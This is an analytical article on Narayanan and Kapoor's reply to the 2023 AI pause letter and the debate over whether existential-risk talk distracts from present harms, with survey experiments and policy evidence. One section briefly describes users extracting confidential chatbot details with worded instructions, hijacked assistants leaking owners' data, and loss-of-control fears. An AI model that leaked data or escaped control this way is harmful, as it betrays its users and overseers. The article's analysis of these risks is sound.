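# Narayanan and Kapoor's Reply to the 2023 AI Pause Letter, and the Dispute over Whether Existential Risk Is a Distraction

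## What the pause letter said and how Narayanan and Kapoor answered it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied almost immediately that the Institute was warning of the wrong dangers. The disagreement is part of a longer dispute about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers think this risk deserves urgent attention, while others think that talking about it distracts from the harm that AI systems already in use are doing.

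The Institute dates from 2014. Its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organizations calling for AI regulation. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, noted that the Institute's stated aims include reducing existential risk from the accidental or intentional misuse of new technologies.

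OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 prompted the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict which words come next and can therefore answer questions, draft documents and write code. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT only the previous November. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described the new model as the latest move in a heated competition among technology companies.

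### The Institute's case

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, after an embargoed copy leaked onto social media. More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of 28 March. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The count was 27,565 in early May and 31,810 by August 2026. The Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organizations, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and the other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign.

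The Institute wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and that a change of that size called for careful planning. Instead, it said, companies were running an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether we should let machines "flood our information channels" with propaganda and falsehood, "automate away all the jobs" (even the fulfilling ones), build "nonhuman minds" that might come to outnumber and replace us, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Institute did not answer these questions, but it argued that such choices "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

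The letter then puts the burden of proof on developers. Under its standard, they should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and the larger a system's possible effects, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the Institute replied that this point had come.

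The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, and the Institute later suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

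The six months were supposed to have a use. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this the Institute wanted lawmakers to set up

- regulators dedicated to AI, with oversight of highly capable systems and tracking of large pools of computing power;
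- watermarking and similar methods for telling synthetic material from real, and for tracing leaked models;
- auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

Much of this list would apply as readily to present harms as to future ones. Liability for harm caused by AI, for instance, would matter even if no one built a superhuman machine. The Institute also asked developers to focus their research on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. The press and critics understandably focused on the pause, which was in the letter's title.

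### Propaganda, or people who trust a wrong answer

Narayanan and Kapoor published their reply in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about AI products that do not do what their sellers claim. They began the post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by agreeing that misinformation, the impact on labor, and safety are three of the main risks of AI. But they complained that in each case the Institute had picked a speculative, futuristic version of the risk and ignored the version that was already hurting people. For each risk, they then contrasted a "speculative harm" with a "real harm".

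The speculative misinformation harm is that propagandists will run malicious campaigns that flood the public with false text, because language models make it easy to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the harder part is getting the text in front of people, and that language models do little to help with this. As evidence, they said that models good enough for the job had been freely available for some time, but nobody had yet seen a prominent campaign that used them.

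Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same case earlier that month in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay prompted by the leak of a Meta model meant for researchers. The essay was less dismissive than the post because it included a qualification that the post omits. They thought language models' ability to hold personalized conversations, which can be much more persuasive than a single mass message, was probably the biggest threat the models posed in disinformation and fraud.

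The harm Narayanan and Kapoor called real occurs without anyone intending it. Developers train language models to produce plausible statements, which may be false, and people rely on them even when accuracy matters. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on the output of automated systems automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

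Automation bias is a tendency whose strength varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is real, but we can't assume that most people respond to machines this way most of the time.

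Narayanan and Kapoor's main example came from CNET, a technology news site that had used an AI tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The count is accurate, but it includes both large and small errors. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* quotes CNET's editor-in-chief as saying that only a "small number" needed substantial correction, while others had faults such as an incomplete company name. One of the serious errors was a claim that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300.

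The post doesn't mention that CNET's editors had outlined the stories, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication, as CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports. This detail makes the case a good illustration, because the compound-interest error got past people whose job was to catch it.

Their other example is weaker. A Twitter thread had gone viral about a dog saved by ChatGPT's diagnosis, and Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that we will not hear about the many cases in which a wrong diagnosis hurt someone. This is a fair warning that successes get more attention than failures, but they cited no evidence of how many such cases there were.

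### The end of work, or underpaid work

The Institute's question about automating "all the jobs" rested on its claim about human-competitive systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor disputed. GPT-4's release had generated excitement about its performance on exams written for people, including the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the Institute took OpenAI's results at face value, even though performance on a test designed for humans is weak evidence of how useful a model will be in an actual job.

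OpenAI's announcement partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. *GPT-4* reports a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. The same passage describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The Institute's phrase, "human-competitive at general tasks", omits that qualification. However, the Institute cited two works for the phrase, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention only OpenAI's technical report. The other was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with GPT-4.

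Narayanan and Kapoor accused the letter of criti-hype, a term from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, for criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims. Sharma (2024) shows in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* how criti-hype can misdirect policy. Some companies sell software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, though the scientific basis for this is very poor. A US senator worried aloud that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy, a warning that also advertises the product. Sharma argues that a lawmaker who starts from that worry might ban the software at protests but leave it in use in hiring, where it does harm because it does not work.

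Whether the charge of hype fits the pause letter depends on what GPT-4 and its successors can do. Emotion recognition systems lack the ability claimed for them, so a critic who assumes they have it is plainly spreading hype. But if language models really were becoming competitive with people across many tasks, an alarmed description of them might please their makers and still be correct. The Institute made this argument in reply to the objection, writing that current systems were already human-competitive at a wide variety of tasks, and that while it might be wrong about where they were heading, the consequences would be profound if it was right.

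Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the real harm from AI tools would be a shift of power from workers to a few companies, a subtler change than mass unemployment. They pointed to artists, whose pictures companies had used to build image generators without payment or credit, and to workers who had filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.

That figure comes from Perrigo's (2023) investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Sama, an outsourcing firm, employed about three dozen people in Kenya to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI was paying Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama disputed the wages, giving a range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 had to cover all its costs. The post is slightly wrong to describe these workers as filtering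 ChatGPT's inputs and outputs. They labeled examples that OpenAI used to build an automatic filter, and Sama ended the work in February 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. This correction doesn't affect the wage or the distress that all four of Perrigo's interviewees described.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that a pause on new training would not affect models already in use. They suggested that a government could treat artists more fairly by taxing AI companies and spending the money on the arts. They admitted that there wasn't the political will even to consider this, and they thought that "feel-good interventions" such as a pause distracted from these harder debates.

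### Lost civilization, or leaked data

The Institute's remaining two questions, about nonhuman minds and loss of control, matter most for the later dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor grouped both under existential risk and treated the fear as one that science fiction had prepared people to feel. They made one concession: "We recognize the need to think about the long-term impact of AI." They largely withdrew it in the next sentence, where they wrote that these "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks.

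Narayanan and Kapoor object that worrying about an AI catastrophe distracts from other problems. They do not argue that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, or estimate how likely one is.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted this with a real harm, security risks. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market by typing carefully worded instructions. The danger would grow as companies connected language models to other software. A hacker could make a personal assistant built on such a model reveal its owner's private data or shut down systems, and a malicious program might even spread between models across the internet.

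Of these security problems, only the leaks had already happened. The hijacked assistants and the worms were forecasts, so the distinction between "speculative" and "real" risks cannot simply be one between future and present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's better reason for giving security priority is that existing models were already vulnerable to these attacks, whereas the takeover scenario requires machines far beyond anything available in 2023. That reason is sensible, but it differs from the post's opening claim that the real version of each problem "is already harming people".

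### Four claims in one post

Narayanan and Kapoor run several arguments together, at a pace that suits a quick reply. Taken apart, they come to four:

- **Reality:** the present version of each risk is the real one.
- **Distraction:** talk of the speculative version takes attention and resources away from the present one.
- **Company interest:** exaggerating what AI can do serves the companies that the Institute wanted to restrain.
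- **Remedy:** a pause is the wrong response.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A real danger can distract from other concerns, as a war can draw attention away from road safety, and an imaginary one may divert nothing if the people who worry about it would never have worked on anything else. Whether existential risk is a distraction therefore depends on where attention and money went, not on how plausible a machine takeover is. The Institute denied that work on existential risk competes with work on present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor among harms that already deserved work, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive".

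Narayanan and Kapoor ended by recommending *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the real-world risks of language models, and work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The Institute had cited both groups in the first footnote of its letter, so its staff evidently knew the literature on present harms. This is a small point in the Institute's favor, but a footnote gives that work little prominence, and none of the four questions in the body of the letter describes harm that anyone had yet suffered.

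Narayanan and Kapoor described two ways that talk about AI risk might serve companies' interests. First, talk of nearly human machines makes their developers look extraordinarily skilled. Second, talk of malicious users gives developers an excuse for secrecy, which shuts out academics who could find security flaws. As an example of the second, they wrote that OpenAI had cited disinformation as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. The sentence in OpenAI's technical report, reproduced in the reference page *GPT-4*, is more general and cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding details. Even if companies do benefit in both ways, a policy that serves their interests can still be right.

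Critics often tie this claim to the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a version of that argument in which talk of existential risk distracts people partly by increasing hype and investment. The paper examines whether each supposed effect occurs and whether the talk causes it, which requires separate evidence.

Someone who thinks extinction likely could still reject a six-month pause as far too short or impossible to enforce, while someone who thinks extinction absurd could welcome the time it would give regulators to catch up with products already on sale. The Institute itself used an argument of the second kind. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt," and the economic and democratic harms listed there do not require a hostile machine.

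Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the pause also does not rely on the odds of catastrophe. They thought that no one could contain language models like nuclear weapons, because the models were too cheap to build and the knowledge was too widespread. They preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection. The nuclear comparison was their own reading of the letter. As precedents for halting a technology, the Institute listed human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

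## Does talk of existential risk draw attention from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources, which implies that present harms would have received more attention, money and lawmaking if people had talked less about extinction. Their post gives no figures for this causal claim, and few of the people who repeated or denied it in 2023 gave any either.

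### The case for distraction

Narayanan put the charge more sharply on Twitter, in a remark that appears in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*. He called the letter's fears "valid long-term concerns" but said "they've been repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". That accuses someone of doing it on purpose, though Narayanan didn't say whom. The distraction argument doesn't depend on this accusation, because people who sincerely hold these fears can draw just as much attention from present harms.

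Some of the researchers the Institute had cited agreed with Narayanan. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper, issued a response on 31 March 2023, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They liked some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion toward imaginary machines. They blamed longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI is doing now. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*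 calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." But the four went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's watermarking proposal, which they had just praised, addresses synthetic media, one of the harms on their list.

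Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but objected to the word "priority", which they took to require urgency as well as importance. They argued that a person using AI could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They added that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be demanding that the data centers shut down, while those who thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance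 should put present harms first, because we can already do something about them.

This argument is mainly about how to rank risks, and it is more careful than the post's. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. But their dilemma leaves out people who think the danger is perhaps ten years away and that preparing for it will take about that long.

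In their Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that making extinction a global priority would take away from work on privacy, labor or biased decision-making. They reasoned that legislatures can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention concentrates on a few subjects.

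Richards and colleagues claimed that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms, but not the reverse. They argued that rules written for hypothetical superintelligent machines may suit present problems badly, while work on present problems, such as detecting manipulation by AI, also helps against future ones. For example, limits on the open release of models make sense if the fear is that an AI will escape human control, but they could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. This is a real conflict between policies, and the best evidence in the essay. The general argument about finite attention is weaker because it would make every AI harm a distraction from every other, so that concern about deepfakes, for instance, would distract from concern about wages or surveillance.

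Many others supported the argument. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* responds to. Bender and Alex Hanna made the same argument in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

### Rivals or allies

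People who worry about extinction had answered this charge before the 2023 letter. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that to deal with AI's present harms, we should recognize them and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harms give no reason to think superintelligence is safe. Climate change is already making wildfires worse, but this doesn't show that it won't cause famines later.

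Some readers defended Acemoglu by saying that public interest in AI is finite. Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, using a distinction from economics. Two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. Nobody says we should worry less about police brutality because it distracts from police faking evidence, since a scandal about either makes people readier to believe the other. Nor does anyone complain that obstruction in Congress distracts from global health, since the two hardly compete. Alexander found it odd that people treat present and future AI risks as substitutes when they treat almost no other pair of public worries that way.

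He made a similar point about money. Funding for work on long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. If they lost interest in AI, he argued, they would spend the money on pandemics or something eccentric, not on research into algorithmic bias.

Alexander did find one kind of case where the trade-off is real. An agency with a fixed budget for disability must choose between researching cures and supporting people who are disabled now. A summit or legislative committee on AI is in a rather similar position. Such forums offered little to compete for in 2021, but a good deal by the end of 2023. Alexander also admitted that he tended to put down research on the risks of present-day AI, so critics who sensed some disdain were right, though he stressed that he didn't speak for the people working on long-term risk.

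The Future of Life Institute denied that the two kinds of work compete. As support, its FAQ listed some policies it had backed, including the EU's AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risk and the Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. This is better evidence than a declaration of concern, because those measures deal largely with products already in use. When the extinction statement drew the same complaint, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that near-term and long-term risks were both within its scope, TIME reported.

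Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had surveyed reactions to the pause letter in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thinks that claims of distraction are usually false and that measures against one kind of AI risk mostly help with the other or don't affect it. In 2025 he argued that any harm ran the other way, because disputes over AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the US administration that people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. He offered this as a political observation, without data.

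### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, writing down 69 hypotheses in advance.

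Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

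The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate risks. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group. An adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

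| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction argument. The exception is the 0.42 drop in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result deserves attention, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely.

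The rise in the first study, the only clearly significant result in the table, is also weaker than it looks. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their "capability" question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately afterward. The title of their paper is therefore firmer than its findings. In the text they write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

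The ratings also don't measure trade-offs. A participant can rate every risk highly, but the argument in Noema is about what people give up when they can't attend to everything. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for months of news coverage, and the participants weren't deciding what a parliament would debate or a foundation would fund. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, but they provide very little evidence about institutions.

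*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which 1,063 respondents judged different warnings about AI, is another reason to doubt that extinction could monopolize public concern. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

### Laws, searches and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* draws much of its evidence about institutions from an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and leans toward the side worried about existential risk, but collected several kinds of evidence and acknowledged how weak each was.

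President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of talk about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes and workers' rights, among other things. This rules out the crudest version of the distraction argument, that present harms vanish from the policy agenda. But we don't know what the order would have contained without the talk of extinction.

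Existential risk did seem to crowd out present harms at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with present harms, and Grunewald found this reasonable for an international meeting. Still, a summit's agenda has limited room, and existential risk took most of this one. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords, by contrast, said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

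Grunewald also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. It was also associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright (95% confidence interval −0.4 to −0.1). This fall is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, since artists were complaining of a present harm in that area.

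Neither number deserves much weight. Most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI. The estimates also assume that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for both topics at once. A busy week of technology news could break that assumption. Grunewald conceded that the model was not accurate.

The remaining evidence concerned Twitter followers and grants. Critics such as Bender and Narayanan gained followers faster during and after the burst of coverage in spring 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to organizations working on present harms, and on 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, without saying over what period. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the pause letter. The growth in followers is easier to interpret, because the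 public debate about extinction seems to have drawn attention to the people who objected to its focus.

### Do the companies gain?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check its rebuttal of the argument with some care.

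The paper is persuasive on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the increase in funding and the fear about AI. The paper is also right that executives in other industries dominated policy debates without predictions of extinction, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down.

The evidence on companies' messages is weaker. The paper notes that Google's chief executive called the biased output of an image generator "unacceptable", but he was responding to a scandal, so the remark tells us little about what the company prefers to discuss. On legislation, the paper points out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto shows that fear of catastrophe did not win, but the distraction argument is about time, and lawmakers and campaigners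 had still spent time on the bill.

The paper also suggests that stoking fear would be risky for companies because it invites regulation. Lazar and colleagues had already explained why companies might welcome regulation. In their view, the rules that industry leaders were proposing against rogue AI would "further cement their power". A large company can often afford requirements that would put a small one out of business. The paper doesn't answer this worry, because it doesn't examine who gains from particular rules.

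Companies do not all have the same interests, however. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among the critics who complained that speculation about the future was displacing current issues, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. A company can use present harms to draw attention away from extinction as easily as the reverse, so we can't settle whether existential risk is a distraction by asking who benefits from the talk.

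The paper's main gap is that none of its four effects is the one described in the Noema essay, where attention is scarce and people copy one another's choices. It answers that argument only briefly, citing Grunewald to say that attention is not always zero-sum. It also concedes that some distraction is possible, for example if cleaning biased data reduces present harms but not existential risk.

### Narayanan changes his mind

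When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, Narayanan publicly called it a nice paper and a good opportunity to admit that "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He explained that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out and had since said so in talks and podcasts. This dates the change to early 2024 at the latest, about a year after the post.

Narayanan distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments had tested, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence public policy. Someone could still have defended the argument by appealing to the effect on coalitions, which an experiment with headlines might not address. Narayanan thought events had not supported that concern either. He wrote that since Biden's executive order there had been many examples of the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions benefiting from each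 other, despite being generally unwilling to work together.

Narayanan was speaking for himself, not Kapoor, and he withdrew only one of the post's four claims. His admission is still some evidence, because he had strong reason to notice if campaigners against existential risk were taking influence away from people like him.

The Institute's own alliances partly support his account. In October 2023 it wrote to congressional leaders with Encode Justice, a youth movement. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), rejected "the false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes, and asked for a licensing system in which independent evaluators would test AI systems for bias and discrimination as well as loss of control. So one demand could serve both causes, at least in principle. But licensing that is strictest for the most capable models is also the sort of rule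 that Lazar and colleagues feared would entrench the leading companies, and a joint letter does not remove that objection.

By 2026 the Institute was seeking much wider support. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a declaration backed by faith groups, labor unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations. It has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), under themes including human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns of machines replacing people as caregivers and companions, and of dangers to privacy and childhood. The Institute evidently sees no need now to neglect such concerns in order to talk about losing control of civilization, though it may simply have learned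 which warnings move people.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers still tend to work apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipated dangers, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the camps as competing for scarce attention and funding. However, their data are titles and abstracts, which can show that the subjects overlap but not whether funding one camp reduced funding for the other.

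A narrower, institutional version of the argument survives as a complaint about who gets invited to meetings. A statement that the AI Now Institute signed with other civil society groups warned that treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further. The signatories included both the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. Meetings have limited seats, so one group can displace another even if public concern for both causes is growing. But the people the signatories wanted included were not all on one side of the dispute over extinction.

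Grunewald came to doubt that the question of distraction was worth so much argument. Grunewald observed that critics dismiss existential risk because they think it is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. If they were shown a better than one-in-ten chance that everyone would die within a few decades, they would presumably agree to make the risk a priority, whatever other issues it displaced. If the chance were reliably known to be minuscule, the risk would deserve no place in policy debates even if it displaced nothing.

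## Which of the risks proved real

The years since 2023 provide little evidence about existential risk, because few of the people who worried about AI causing human extinction expected it to happen by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's nearer-term predictions about misinformation, labor and security are easier to check.

### Wrong answers and the people who rely on them

The clearest evidence that people rely on invented output comes from courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material that courts worldwide have issued since then. Most involve people representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies,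 a barrister in London relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

That dispute is one of at least 25 cases from 2026 reported in Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which describes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments. Not all of the 25 are examples of automation bias. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The officer was misusing a tool that followed instructions, rather than being fooled by a plausible answer. Such counts also include only the cases somebody noticed, so they are evidence that over-reliance happens but don't measure how often.

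Tests of chatbots have the opposite limitation, because they measure errors but not whether people act on those errors. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) describes a study that put real voters' questions to seven AI products before the US midterms. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

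Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the study. The nonprofit behind the study said it had compared answers from the interface with answers from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

We don't know how many voters these errors affected. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, and that only 3% of the political ones ended in advice. But a small share of a very large number of conversations still involves a lot of people, many of whom won't check the answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users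 say they click through to the links.

AI assistants have done worse on questions about the news. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, which is the figure most relevant to the post.

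Narayanan and Kapoor were right to warn that people might rely on language models where accuracy matters. Their suggestion that a "myriad" of users were being hurt has less support. Apart from the court cases, most of the evidence is of bad answers, and harm to users has to be inferred from it.

### Propaganda finds a new channel

The post dismissed the letter's warning about a flood of propaganda, arguing that spreading disinformation is harder than making it. Kapoor and Narayanan tested part of this argument in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they judged that someone could have made similarly misleading material cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. That fits their view that making disinformation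 was never the obstacle. But their sample contained only deepfakes that journalists had found, and what a propagandist would have done without AI is a matter of judgment.

The post's other evidence, that nobody had seen prominent uses of these tools, is out of date. CyberScoop reports that American political campaigns now use deepfakes of their opponents.

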